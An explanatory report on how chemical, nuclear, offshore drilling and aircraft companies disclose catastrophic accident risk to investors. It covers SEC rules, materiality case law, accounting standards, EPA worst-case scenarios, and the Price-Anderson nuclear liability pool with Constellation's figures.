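# How industries facing catastrophic accident risk disclose it to investors

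## What a company must tell investors about an accident that has not happened

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must regularly file reports on their business, their finances and the risks to both. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the stock market, writes most of the rules for those reports. In a few industries, the hardest thing to describe is a catastrophic accident, which is very unlikely in any given year but could cost more than the company is worth.

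Nuclear power, offshore drilling, chemical production and aircraft manufacturing have faced this problem for decades, and each has a defining case. In March 2011, a tsunami caused three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan and led the government to take over the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power. In April 2010, a blowout (an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas from a well) on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and cost the oil company BP more than $60 billion. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide subsidiary's pesticide plant killed thousands of people in the Indian city of Bhopal. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

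BP had enough money to survive the Deepwater Horizon spill, but Tokyo Electric could not cover the cost of the Fukushima accident, and its shareholders lost most of their money. This section covers what a company must tell investors about such a risk before an accident. The SEC wrote its disclosure rules for companies in general, and in places they fit catastrophic accidents poorly.

### Where the accident can appear in a filing

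A company selling shares to the US public for the first time files a prospectus as part of a registration statement on Form S-1. After that, it must file an annual report (Form 10-K) and three quarterly reports a year (Form 10-Q). Many foreign companies, including BP, file their annual report on Form 20-F, which has similar headings. For domestic companies, an SEC rulebook called Regulation S-K lists what the text of these filings must cover. Much of what it requires depends on whether a fact is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would probably take it into account.

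| Part of the filing | Rule | What the company must cover | What this can hold about a future accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business description | Item 101 | Its operations, and the material effects of complying with government regulation | The hazardous work itself, safety licences, sometimes the law on liability |
| Risk factors | Item 105 | The material factors that make the investment speculative or risky | The accident as a possibility, and its consequences |
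| Legal proceedings | Item 103 | Material pending lawsuits, and actions it knows a government authority is considering | Nothing direct; cases about past accidents and violations |
| Management's discussion and analysis | Item 303 | Known trends and uncertainties reasonably likely to affect results materially | New safety rules on the way, rising insurance costs |
| Notes to the accounts | Accounting standards | Possible losses from situations that already exist | Very little before the event |

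Most of what a company writes about a future accident goes into the risk factors section. Until 2005 the SEC required that section only in prospectuses. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival and Disclosure*, the agency's current chairman, Paul Atkins, recalled voting as a commissioner to extend the requirement to annual and quarterly reports. The commissioners expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night", but the section is now, on average, one of the longest in a Form 10-K. In 2020 the SEC tried to shorten it by requiring a summary whenever it ran past fifteen pages, but many companies kept the long version and added a summary.

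Companies have a reason to keep their lists of risk factors long. In Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*, Eric Juergens, a partner at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, says risk factors are "like a free insurance policy", because investors who were warned cannot later sue and claim they didn't know. A company that could have a catastrophic accident will almost certainly warn of it. But because companies warn of nearly everything, including currency swings and the loss of key staff, investors can learn very little from the warning about how likely management thinks the accident is.

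Under Item 303, a company must disclose an uncertainty only if management knows of it and it is "reasonably likely" to have a material effect on the company's results. A blowout that engineers put at one chance in ten thousand a year is far below that threshold, however much damage it would do. An insurer's notice that it will stop covering deepwater wells might well meet it.

Item 103 mostly concerns the past, but it requires companies to report environmental proceedings brought by a government above a fixed dollar amount, even when the sum is trivial for the company. This matters for a chemical producer because a run of small penalties for leaks may be an early sign of a badly kept plant, even though the penalties cost investors little. JD Supra, a legal news service, described the SEC's 2019 proposal to raise the reporting threshold from $100,000 to $300,000. The SEC adopted the change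 in 2020 and also let companies choose a higher threshold, up to $1 million or one percent of current assets, whichever is less.

### What the SEC proposed in 2026

The SEC is reconsidering all of Regulation S-K. It began with executive pay in 2025. In January 2026, Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, asked for public comments on the remaining items by 13 April. More than 100 letters had arrived by July, when Atkins (2026), in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, spoke favorably of a "materiality overlay" proposed by several large law firms. The overlay would let any company omit information that an item requires if it is immaterial to that company. This would change little for Items 105 and 303, which already depend on materiality, but would probably weaken the fixed dollar threshold in Item 103.

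In the February speech, Atkins also suggested two other ideas about risk factors. The SEC or the companies could publish one standard list of risks that apply to nearly every company, and each filing would refer to it. Or the SEC could protect companies from fraud claims for not mentioning publicised events that are likely to affect most companies. Atkins gave natural disasters as an example of a risk for the standard list. A nuclear operator would find it hard to separate that general risk from its own accident risk, since the Fukushima accident began with an earthquake and a tsunami.

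The SEC issued formal proposals in May. One would let companies replace their three quarterly reports with a single half-yearly one (Atkins, 2026, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*). Another would keep the wording of Item 105 but change who must follow it. According to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations*, non-accelerated filers would no longer have to include risk factors in annual and quarterly reports, but large accelerated filers still would. To qualify as a large accelerated filer, a company would need 60 months of reporting history and shares worth at least $2 billion, up from $700 million, held by outside investors for two consecutive years, according to the SEC's fact sheet.

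The 60 months matter most here because every newly public company would belong to the lighter class for five years, whatever its size, as Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories and Increased Access to Scaled Disclosure* explains. The big listed oil, chemical and aircraft companies would go on writing risk factors as before. A newcomer larger than any of them, such as a newly listed AI developer, would have to include risk factors in its prospectus but not in its annual reports for five years. Many newcomers would probably include them anyway, for the reason Juergens gives.

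The SEC's November proposal on executive pay, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), does not list Items 101, 103, 105 or 303 among the rules it would amend. As of early December 2026, those four items have not changed in substance since 2020.

### Weighing probability against size

The Supreme Court's definition of a material fact, which Atkins quotes, requires "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important". This definition works well for a fact such as last year's revenue, but less well for an event that may never happen.

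Courts decide whether an uncertain event is material using a test from a case about good news. In the 1960s, insiders at the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur bought its shares before the public learned that a first drill hole in Ontario pointed to a rich ore deposit. The defendants argued that the result was not material because one hole proves little. The federal appeals court in New York disagreed in 1968. In a passage that Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reprints, it said materiality depends on a "balancing of both the indicated probability that the event will occur" and its expected size, "in light of the totality of the company activity". The Supreme Court adopted this approach in 1988 in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, a case about a manufacturer that had denied being in merger talks, and said materiality depends on the facts of each case.

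Lawyers often read the test as a multiplication. Take a company worth $20 billion that earns $2 billion a year and runs one hazardous plant. Suppose the plant has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that costs $50 billion. The expected cost is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \$50 \text{ billion} = \$5 \text{ million a year.}$$

The expected cost is a quarter of one percent of profit. Accountants often use five percent of profit, here $100 million, as a rough first threshold for what matters. Judged on expected cost alone, the accident seems too small to disclose.

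A 1-in-10 yearly chance of a $50 million fire has the same expected cost, $5 million a year. The company would pay for the fire out of a few days' earnings. The $50 billion accident would cost two and a half times what the company is worth, so the company would not survive to recover the loss in later accident-free years. The risk also grows with the number of plants and years. With ten such plants running independently for thirty years, the chance of at least one accident is $1 - 0.9999^{300}$, or about 3 percent, a large enough chance of losing everything that most investors would want to know about it.

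For an investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies, the expected cost of an accident is roughly the right measure if the damage stays inside one company, because the others carry on. But catastrophic accidents tend to hurt other companies too. After Fukushima, Japan shut down the reactors of every operator in the country, and after the Deepwater Horizon accident the US government halted deepwater drilling for months, including by companies that had nothing to do with the well.

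A second distortion runs the other way, because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. In the example they lose $20 billion, so their expected cost is $2 million a year, and the other $30 billion falls on lenders, victims or taxpayers. Shareholders would lose the same amount if the accident did $500 billion of harm instead of $50 billion. Atkins holds that information is material only if it helps investors evaluate financial returns. On that view, harm to others matters only to the extent that it costs the company money. A filing can therefore follow the rule exactly and be complete for shareholders while describing only a fraction of the harm.

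The courts' test can account for ruin because it considers the event's size in light of the company's whole activity, and balances size and probability rather than multiplying them. But it sets no numerical threshold. A commentary on *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* from New York University's law school asks whether the threshold is $1 million, $10 million or another figure, and warns that juries may misjudge how probable an event was once they know it happened. Company lawyers know this, so a company that an accident could ruin nearly always mentions the risk. The test gives them much less guidance on whether to disclose the accident's likelihood, its possible size or who would pay for it.

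### What the accounts record beforehand

Auditors audit a company's accounts but not its risk factors, and the company normally records nothing on its balance sheet for an accident that has not happened.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that sets US accounting standards, deals with possible losses in a part of its rulebook known as ASC 450-20. The subject is the loss contingency, a possible loss from an existing situation whose outcome depends on future events. A pending lawsuit is the usual example. The company must make an accrual, that is, record the loss before paying it, when two conditions hold:

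1. It is probable that, by the date of the accounts, an asset had already lost value or the company had already incurred a liability.
2. The company can reasonably estimate the amount.

If either condition is not met but the chance of a loss is more than remote, the company describes the matter in the notes and either estimates the loss or says it cannot. If the chance is remote, the company usually does not have to disclose the matter.

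A company cannot record a loss from an accident that has not happened, however likely the accident is, because the loss must be "already incurred". A company with a thousand small sites that has long had about two fires a year can be nearly certain of a fire next year, but it still cannot record the loss now, because the sites are standing and nobody has a claim. The Board set this rule in 1975. Some companies had been building up reserves for self-insurance (bearing losses themselves) or for catastrophes in quiet years, and charging losses against them in bad ones, which made profits look steadier than the business was. Such a reserve was an accounting entry and did not by itself set any cash aside. The international standards that BP uses lead to the same result, because they also require a present obligation from a past event.

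ASC 450-20 also does not require a company to disclose risks that it has left uninsured or underinsured, though it does not discourage the disclosure. A separate standard on risks and uncertainties, ASC 275, requires notes on such things as dependence on a single customer, but expressly excludes the possible effects of sudden catastrophes. The company in the example could carry no insurance against its $50 billion accident, and its audited accounts could comply in full without mentioning it.

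If the lack of insurance makes the shares materially riskier, Item 105 requires the company to say so in the risk factors. Management judges what is material, no auditor gives an opinion on the disclosure, and no particular figure is required. The company accrues losses only after an accident, often in stages as the bills come in.

### Liability for leaving the accident out

How much a company risks by silence depends heavily on which document it is silent in.

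A stricter standard applies to the prospectus. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact, or omitted one that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Buyers do not have to prove intent to deceive. The company cannot defend itself by showing that it took care, but its directors and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably. So if Item 105 required a warning about the accident and the prospectus had none, the omission alone can support a claim.

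Most investors who sue over annual and quarterly reports must rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud, which requires them to show intent or recklessness. The Supreme Court limited these claims further in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids in large tanks. According to the investors, its biggest single product was a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content near 3 percent. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a cap of 0.5 percent on the sulphur in ship fuel, starting in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil was shrinking, and its shares fell about 41 percent.

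Moab Partners, an investor, sued. It argued that Item 303 required Macquarie to disclose the cap as a known uncertainty, and that violating Item 303 was enough for a fraud claim. The appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument. The justices reasoned that Rule 10b-5(b) forbids leaving out facts that readers need in order not to be misled by "statements made", so an investor must first point to a statement. In the Court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake tells a half-truth if he says to his parents that he had dessert, and makes a pure omission if he says nothing. Private investors can sue under this part of the rule only over half-truths.

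The SEC can still enforce Item 303 after the ruling. The ruling also does not affect section 11, because Congress expressly covered pure omissions there, and the contrast with the fraud provisions was part of the justices' reasoning. Moab's suit included both a section 11 claim and a fraud claim, according to the Second Circuit's decision in *City of Riviera Beach Gen. Emps. Ret. Sys. v. MacQuarie*.

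After the ruling, investors would struggle to sue under Rule 10b-5(b) if a driller's annual report said nothing about its blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. If the report said that the driller tests the valves regularly but left out that several had failed, that statement could count as a half-truth. Most of the penalties and lawsuits that followed real accidents were based on statements like this. A cautious lawyer could reasonably conclude that a broad warning is safe, silence about the details is fairly safe, and a partial account of the company's safety record is dangerous. That approach seems unlikely to help investors who want to know about the valves.

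Since 1995 a statutory safe harbor has shielded some forward-looking statements from investor lawsuits. A listed company that predicts fewer accidents from a new safety programme is protected if it labels the prediction as forward-looking and adds meaningful cautionary statements about what could go wrong. It is also protected if the investor cannot prove that the company knew the prediction was false. The statute does not protect statements of present or past fact, such as a claim about how the valves performed last year, or the audited accounts.

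Congress left initial public offerings out of the safe harbor for forecasts. A company going public can rely only on the courts' older "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading. It therefore faces the strictest liability for omissions and has the weakest protection for forecasts in the same document, when investors have the shortest record of its safety to judge.

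## Describing the accident, with chemical producers as the main case

A company that warns investors about a catastrophic accident must choose how much detail to give. It could name the plant and the substance, say how many people live nearby, and estimate the cost of the damage. Chemical producers are a good test case because US law already makes them work out much of this for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), yet they give investors a much vaguer account. The owner of any plant that holds more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals must give the EPA a worst-case scenario, meaning the most damaging accident that the agency's rules require it to analyse.

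### What chemical producers tell investors

Westlake, a Texas company that makes chlorine, PVC and other plastics, lists its hazards in its annual report for 2025. They include pipeline ruptures, explosions, fires, releases of toxic gas, sabotage and terrorist attacks, and Westlake warns that they can cause "loss of life" and "catastrophic damage". It also tells investors that losing any one of its chemical plants, or shutting one for a long time, would have a material adverse effect on the company. This statement concerns lost business and doesn't identify which plant could do the most harm to people off site.

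Huntsman, which makes ingredients for polyurethane foams, has a similar list but also admits something unusual. It says that other companies own or control some of the equipment at its plants, and that it has only limited control over those companies and may not have fully included them in its safety programmes. An investor could ask which plants and equipment this applies to.

The vaguest description is in Dow's *2025 Annual Report*. Under "Operational Event", Dow lists maintenance, transport, cyberattacks, the use of AI in process controls, pandemics and severe weather. Dow warns that any of these could lead to an event "significant in scale" that affects "neighbors or the public at large". The passage does not mention explosions or toxic gas. Dow has owned Union Carbide, the company behind the Bhopal plant, since 2001. Elsewhere in its risk factors, Dow puts Union Carbide's liability for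 asbestos claims at $708 million.

LyondellBasell, another large producer, mentions "leaks, explosions, fires" in its *Sustainability Report 2025*. They are in the standard list of cautions about forward-looking statements, along with tariffs, strikes and labor shortages.

| In the risk factor on accidents | Westlake | Huntsman | Dow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosions and toxic releases | Yes | Yes | No |
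| Deaths as a possibility | Yes | Yes | No; harm to neighbors and the public |
| A particular plant | No | No | No; only the US Gulf Coast, for hurricanes |
| A particular substance | No | No | No |
| Number of people at risk | No | No | No |
| Cost of a serious accident | No | No | No |
| Insurance | "cannot be fully insured"; no amounts | "not fully insured"; no amounts | Not mentioned |

These companies can be exact when a rule requires it. Westlake names its Natrium plant in West Virginia because the plant exceeded the limits in its wastewater permit and may have to pay more than $1 million. Item 103, the rule on legal proceedings, sets a dollar threshold for such cases, so the company has little room to decide whether investors would care. Westlake also expects to spend about $103 million on environmental compliance in 2026 and $125 million in 2027. It does name chlorine when discussing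 rail transport, but its concern there is that stricter rules could make shipping it more expensive.

Westlake and Huntsman both carry property, business-interruption and casualty insurance that they believe is customary in the industry, and Huntsman also has a policy for pollution liability. Both warn that some cover may shrink or become unavailable. Huntsman writes that premiums and deductibles "can increase", while Westlake reports that its own have already increased, partly because of past claims.

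Neither company states in these passages how much its insurers would pay for one accident, or how much the company would have to pay before the cover starts. Without those two figures, an investor can't tell whether a $1 billion accident would cost Westlake $50 million or $900 million. Both companies are in effect self-insured for whatever their policies leave out, though neither calls it that here. Dow describes no accident insurance in its risk factors, although its section on cybersecurity mentions a policy for cyberattacks.

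### How a company calculates the worst case for the EPA

In 1990, six years after the Bhopal disaster, Congress ordered the EPA to regulate chemical accident risks. The agency issued its main rule, the Risk Management Program, in 1996. Nearly 12,000 facilities are now covered, and each must file a plan that describes its accident history, prevention work, emergency response and worst-case scenario.

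For a toxic gas, the company calculates the scenario as follows:

1. It finds the single vessel or pipe whose failure would send a dangerous concentration of gas furthest. This is usually the largest one. If the company has a written rule that limits how full the vessel may be, it can use that lower quantity.
2. It assumes that the entire contents escape in ten minutes. It may count a passive barrier, such as a building around the tank, but it must ignore alarms, automatic valves and anything else that needs power or a person.
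3. It assumes weather that disperses gas slowly, with stable air and a wind of 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace.
4. It works out how far the gas travels before it thins to a set concentration, called the endpoint. Most people could breathe air at the endpoint for up to an hour without serious lasting harm.
5. It draws a circle with that distance as the radius, estimates from census data how many people live inside, and notes any schools, hospitals, prisons and parks.

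For a flammable substance, the company assumes that a vapour cloud explodes, and the circle ends where the blast would be just strong enough to partly demolish houses.

The EPA's guidance works through an example with a tank of 2,500 pounds of diborane, a toxic gas that chipmakers use. Spread over ten minutes, the release rate is

$$\frac{2{,}500 \text{ pounds}}{10 \text{ minutes}} = 250 \text{ pounds per minute.}$$

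The endpoint for diborane is 0.0011 milligrams per litre of air. The company divides the release rate by the endpoint and gets roughly 230,000. In the EPA's table for a ten-minute release in a built-up area, this corresponds to a distance of about 8.1 miles.

The last step needs a real location, but a hypothetical one shows the scale. A circle with a radius of 8.1 miles covers about 206 square miles. At 3,000 people per square mile, as in a fairly dense suburb, the company would report a population of about 620,000 for a tank that holds little more than a ton of gas.

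That number is not a forecast of casualties, because the wind would carry the gas in one direction. Most people in the circle would never breathe it, and many of those who did would breathe it at levels close to the endpoint. The method also leaves out probability. According to Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, over 175 million Americans live under the threat of chemical disasters. An investor can't work out from a figure like this how often to expect a disaster.

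The ten-minute assumption is also severe. In August 2016, days before Westlake completed its purchase of the Natrium plant's owner, a railcar at the plant cracked and lost its whole load of 178,400 pounds of chlorine. Nobody died. The release took about two and a half hours, so the average rate was one-fifteenth of the rate used in the EPA's method for the same quantity. But the method can also be too mild, because it covers only one vessel or process at a time and a large explosion can rupture several.

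Companies must also file at least one "alternative" scenario, which is more likely than the worst case and may assume that valves and alarms work. The worst case helps determine how strictly the EPA regulates a plant, so the company's engineers and managers already have to take it seriously. As EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) explains, a process qualifies for the lightest set of duties only if there are no homes, schools or other public places inside its worst-case zone and no accident has had effects off the site in the previous five years.

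### Who may see the scenario

In the late 1990s the EPA intended to put chemical facilities' risk management plans on the internet. Security officials objected that terrorists could use the worst-case scenarios in them to choose targets, and in 1999 Congress restricted access to that part of the plans.

The public can now read the scenarios only in federal reading rooms, unless a company chooses to publish its own. According to EPA, each reader may view scenarios for ten facilities a year anywhere in the country, plus any whose danger zone reaches the area where the reader lives or works. An analyst comparing several large producers would quickly reach that limit. EPA also concedes that reading rooms are few, even in large states, and generally far from the communities at risk.

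Congress left the rest of each plan unrestricted, but people have since disputed how easily the public should be able to get it. EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) recounts that a 2017 rule widened public access and added safety duties, a 2019 rule removed most of the changes, and a 2024 rule restored many of them. Under the 2024 rule, people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant can ask its owner for information about the chemicals, and the owner has 45 days to answer. The EPA also opened a website with most of the unrestricted data.

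In March 2025 the agency announced it was reconsidering the 2024 rule, and in February 2026 it proposed to undo much of the rule. Owners would no longer have to answer requests. The website would stay and list each plant's regulated substances, accident history and emergency contacts, but it would lose its map, and users could search only by county or facility name. The EPA also asked for comments on closing the website.

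The EPA estimates that the whole proposal would save about $235 million to $240 million a year. Most of the savings would come from dropping requirements to study and adopt safer technologies, and only about $13 million from the changes to public information. According to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the comment period had closed by August and a final rule was likely later in the year.

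Investors have the most to lose from the closure of the website, because a plant's accident history is the best safety evidence they can get without visiting a reading room. Under the new search limits, an investor in Dow would also need a list of Dow's plants, by county or by name, before looking any of them up. No version of the proposal would put the worst-case distances or populations online.

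### What regulators ask of the other three industries

Offshore drillers must estimate a worst-case discharge, the amount of oil that could escape each day if they lost control of the well. In its 2009 exploration plan for Macondo, the well that the Deepwater Horizon was drilling, BP put this at 162,000 barrels a day. After the blowout, government scientists estimated that the well had initially released about 62,000 barrels a day, less than half BP's figure. The plan also claimed that BP could respond to a worst-case spill, and that claim proved less reliable.

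The figure would have been useful to investors. Suppose an analyst had assumed that BP would need 30 days to stop the flow. At 162,000 barrels a day, that comes to 4.86 million barrels. The maximum federal civil penalty at the time was $1,100 a barrel without gross negligence, so the fine alone could have reached

$$4.86 \text{ million} \times \$1{,}100 \approx \$5.3 \text{ billion,}$$

or about a third of BP's profit for 2009. The real flow was slower and lasted 87 days, but the government's estimate of the total was almost the same, at 4.9 million barrels. That was partly luck. Still, even a rough calculation would have shown that one well could cost BP billions of dollars before it paid for any cleanup or compensation. BP's annual report for 2009, which came out weeks before the blowout, warned in general terms of oil escaping from its operations and did not include the discharge figure.

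Since 1957, nuclear regulators have published estimates of the deaths and injuries an accident could cause. That year, the US Atomic Energy Commission calculated that a worst-case accident at a reactor 30 miles from a large city could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. In 1982, Sandia National Laboratories, working for the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), found that the worst combination of radioactive release and weather could cause about 100,000 early deaths at one site. Thirty years later, the NRC modelled severe accidents at two plants, Peach Bottom and Surry, and found essentially no risk of early deaths, in part because the releases would develop slowly enough for people to leave.

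The first two studies looked for the worst outcome, while in its 2012 study the NRC modelled a few accidents it considered important and assumed that evacuation would mostly work. An operator that wanted to give its investors a figure could find official support for almost any number between zero and 100,000. Operators' annual reports usually give the legal limit on liability instead.

Aircraft regulators start from the probability of a failure. Under Federal Aviation Administration guidance, a failure that would cause a crash with many deaths should have a chance of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. For a fleet that flies ten million hours a year, this means at most about one such crash per century from each type of failure. The target depends on how severe the manufacturer judges the failure to be. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within seconds to an unwanted activation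 of MCAS, the software involved in both 737 MAX crashes, so it classified that failure as less than catastrophic and the strictest target did not apply. Boeing's annual reports contain neither the general targets nor the analyses behind a particular aircraft. The targets are public elsewhere, but the analyses mostly stay with the manufacturer and the regulator.

In all four industries, regulators have more specific information than investors get. Most of it is not in dollars, so a company would usually have to convert miles, barrels or probabilities into a cost before using it in a filing. Two chemical accidents show how hard that can be.

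### Bhopal and Port Neches

US law sets no overall limit on what a company must pay for a chemical accident, so Westlake has no legal maximum to disclose. Nuclear operators and offshore drillers, by contrast, have statutory limits on at least some claims. A chemical producer's liability depends mostly on state injury law, federal pollution law and what juries decide, although some states restrict particular items such as punitive damages. In practice, the limit is what the company that owns the plant can pay, plus whatever the victims can recover from its parent.

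The deadliest industrial accident in history occurred at a plant in Bhopal owned by an Indian company in which Union Carbide held 50.9 percent. India accounted for only about 2 percent of Union Carbide's sales. Bhopal would have ranked near the bottom of Union Carbide's plants by the business the parent would lose, which is the measure Westlake uses in its warning about plant closures.

By most accounts, Union Carbide had about $200 million of liability insurance. The Indian government claimed more than $3 billion on behalf of the victims and sued in New York, where damages would probably have been far higher than in India. In 1986 a federal judge sent the case to the Indian courts, and in February 1989 Union Carbide and its Indian affiliate settled for $470 million. More than half a million people eventually received compensation, so the $470 million came to less than $1,000 each on average.

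Insurance and money that Union Carbide had already set aside covered much of the settlement. In its report for 1988, the company recorded a final charge of 43 cents a share, in a year when it earned nearly $5 a share. Later studies of the stock market's reaction found that its share price had fallen by much more than 43 cents in the weeks after the accident. The Indian government went back to court for more money, but India's Supreme Court rejected its last petition in 2023.

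An investor who had read an accurate description of the accident in 1983, with thousands of deaths in a crowded city, would probably have expected it to destroy the company. Shareholders lost less than that, mainly because of where the victims lived and which court heard their claims. A comparable release in Texas or Louisiana would almost certainly cost the owner far more per victim.

The accident at TPC Group did much less harm to people, but the company still failed. On 27 November 2019, explosions wrecked its plant in Port Neches, Texas, which made butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The US Chemical Safety Board found that a solid polymer had built up in an unused length of pipe until the pipe burst. Nobody died, but several workers were injured and officials told more than 50,000 people to leave their homes.

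TPC lost most of the plant's production and faced thousands of claims from neighbors. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2022 with about $1.3 billion of debt, and its lenders took over the company. TPC blamed the bankruptcy on the explosion, a winter storm, and high costs for energy and raw materials. In 2024 it agreed to pay more than $30 million in criminal fines and civil penalties and to spend about $80 million on safety improvements.

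Westlake's warning about losing a single plant describes this kind of accident well. A long shutdown can bankrupt a small producer with a lot of debt, even if injury claims are modest. TPC had been privately owned since 2012, so it had no public shareholders to warn, but its bondholders needed the same information.

The two cases suggest that one number would not be enough. The EPA's method would have indicated the danger at Bhopal, where toxic gas reached a large population, but the number of people inside a circle around a plant has little to do with how long the plant stays shut. An investor would need to know the possible harm to outsiders, how much business depends on each plant, and the insurance for both.

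### Why companies keep the description vague

Security is the reason for withholding plant information that has the most official support. During the debate over the 2024 rule, industry groups argued that wider access to this information would help terrorists and hackers. In response, EPA cited a 2021 study of deliberate attacks on industrial sites. The researchers found 84 incidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries, but their database contained no terrorist attack on a North American process plant since the 1970s, excluding transport and pipelines. EPA knows of no new data linking public access to more attacks.

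This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the worst-case scenarios have been hard to get since 1999 and secrecy may have prevented some attacks. But the security argument applies mainly to details such as what each tank holds. Without naming the plant, a company could state the cost of its worst accident, or the largest population within range of a worst-case accident at any of its plants. The 1999 law allows this, since companies remain free to publish their own scenarios.

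Lawyers worry more about litigation. If a company tells investors that an explosion could kill 500 people and one later does, the victims' lawyers will quote the filing as proof that the company knew the risk. But they could often get the version given to the regulator by demanding the company's documents in court, so withholding the estimate from investors gives limited protection. Giving a figure that proves too low is a more serious problem. Investors who read that the worst case is $2 billion will feel misled when the bill reaches $10 billion, and BP's penalties over its statements about the Deepwater Horizon flow rate show that misleading investors can be expensive.

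Vague warnings also carry a legal risk. The safe harbor for forecasts requires meaningful cautionary statements, and courts give little weight to boilerplate that any company in the industry could have written. Westlake's list of hazards would fit almost any chemical producer. A warning that named the main danger at its largest plants would probably protect the company better, if it was accurate and made clear that worse accidents were possible.

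The best argument for vagueness is that a precise figure would look more reliable than it is. The NRC's experience supports this, as does the chlorine release at Natrium, where the actual release rate was far below what the EPA's method would have assumed. But leaving out the figure may not help anyone. A company could give a range and state its assumptions, as it already does for pensions, where small changes in interest rates or life expectancy can move the liability by hundreds of millions of dollars. Dow's $708 million figure for asbestos includes the future cost of defending and processing claims, which nobody can know exactly. Dow can base that estimate on decades of data from thousands of claims, though, whereas for a worst-case explosion it would have to rely on a model.

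## Stating a legal limit and a shared pool, as nuclear operators do

A US nuclear operator can tell investors the most it would owe the public after an accident without estimating how bad the accident might be. The Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 federal law, caps companies' liability for one accident and divides the bill among the country's reactor owners. Constellation Energy, which has the largest US nuclear fleet, publishes its share in dollars. None of the chemical producers discussed above gives investors a comparable figure.

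The cap applies only to claims from the public. The owner of the damaged plant also loses a reactor and has to clean up the site, and the Act doesn't limit those costs.

### How the Price-Anderson Act divides the bill

In the 1950s, the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear plants, but insurers would cover only about $60 million of claims per plant, less than one percent of the $7 billion of property damage in the government's worst-case study. According to the NRC, Congress wanted to remove this barrier to private investment and ensure that victims could be compensated. It capped total claims at $560 million per accident and promised that the government would pay the $500 million that insurers would not. In 1975, Congress began replacing the government's share with a pool that reactor owners fund.

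The money for an accident at a large reactor now comes from these sources, in order:

1. The primary layer is $500 million of liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. The owner of each site must buy it from American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies that share the risk.
2. The secondary layer is the owners' pool. If claims exceed $500 million, the owners of all reactors of at least 100 megawatts pay the excess in equal amounts per reactor, up to about $158 million each. Such a payment is called a retrospective premium, because an owner owes it only after a loss has occurred.
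3. If claims are higher still, the owners pay a surcharge of up to 5 percent, which raises the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor.
4. Beyond that, Congress decides whether victims receive more and who pays for it.

The pool has 95 members: 94 operating reactors and one at San Onofre in California that closed in 1992. The cap is therefore

$$\$0.5 \text{ billion} + 95 \times \$165.9 \text{ million} \approx \$16.3 \text{ billion.}$$

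Some documents give $15.5 billion instead. As the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains, the lower figure leaves out the surcharge.

Reactor owners would pay into the pool only after an accident. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year for one accident, so the pool can raise about $2.3 billion a year and would take almost seven years to pay out in full. The Congressional Research Service notes that this limit protects the owners' finances but may delay payments to the public. Once payments pass 15 percent of the available funds, a federal court must also approve a plan for who gets paid first.

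The pool has never had to pay. The largest claims followed the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the primary layer. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average site paid a premium of about $1.5 million in 2025. That is 0.3 percent of the $500 million it covers, so the insurers must expect to lose the full amount at a given site less often than once every 330 years or so.

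The Act doesn't specify where money above the cap would come from. Ordinary US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a family that had to abandon its house near a plant could not claim on its home insurance.

Congress last extended the Act in 2024, for 40 years, to the end of 2065. The expiry date affects only new reactors, since existing ones keep their protection for as long as they operate. The pool can still shrink, however, because each reactor that leaves reduces it by up to $166 million. *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech*, a 2023 argument for renewal from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, held that further closures were unlikely and that the pool would remain large even if they continued.

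### Constellation's insurance note, line by line

Unlike most audited accounts, those in Constellation Energy's *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2025 cover a future accident in some detail, probably because the law already commits the company to pay if it occurs. Under "Commitments and Contingencies", one of the notes to the accounts gives these figures:

| Item in the note | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
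| Cap on public claims from one incident | $16.3 billion | Insurers, then all reactor owners |
| Liability insurance for each site | $500 million | Insurers |
| Pool for claims above that | About $15.8 billion | All reactor owners |
| Constellation's share of the pool | About $3.5 billion | Constellation |
| The most it would pay into the pool in one year, per incident | $520 million | Constellation |
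| Property insurance for each site | $1.5 billion; the NRC requires $1.06 billion | The industry's mutual insurer |
| Possible extra premium to the mutual insurer, per year | About $297 million | Constellation |

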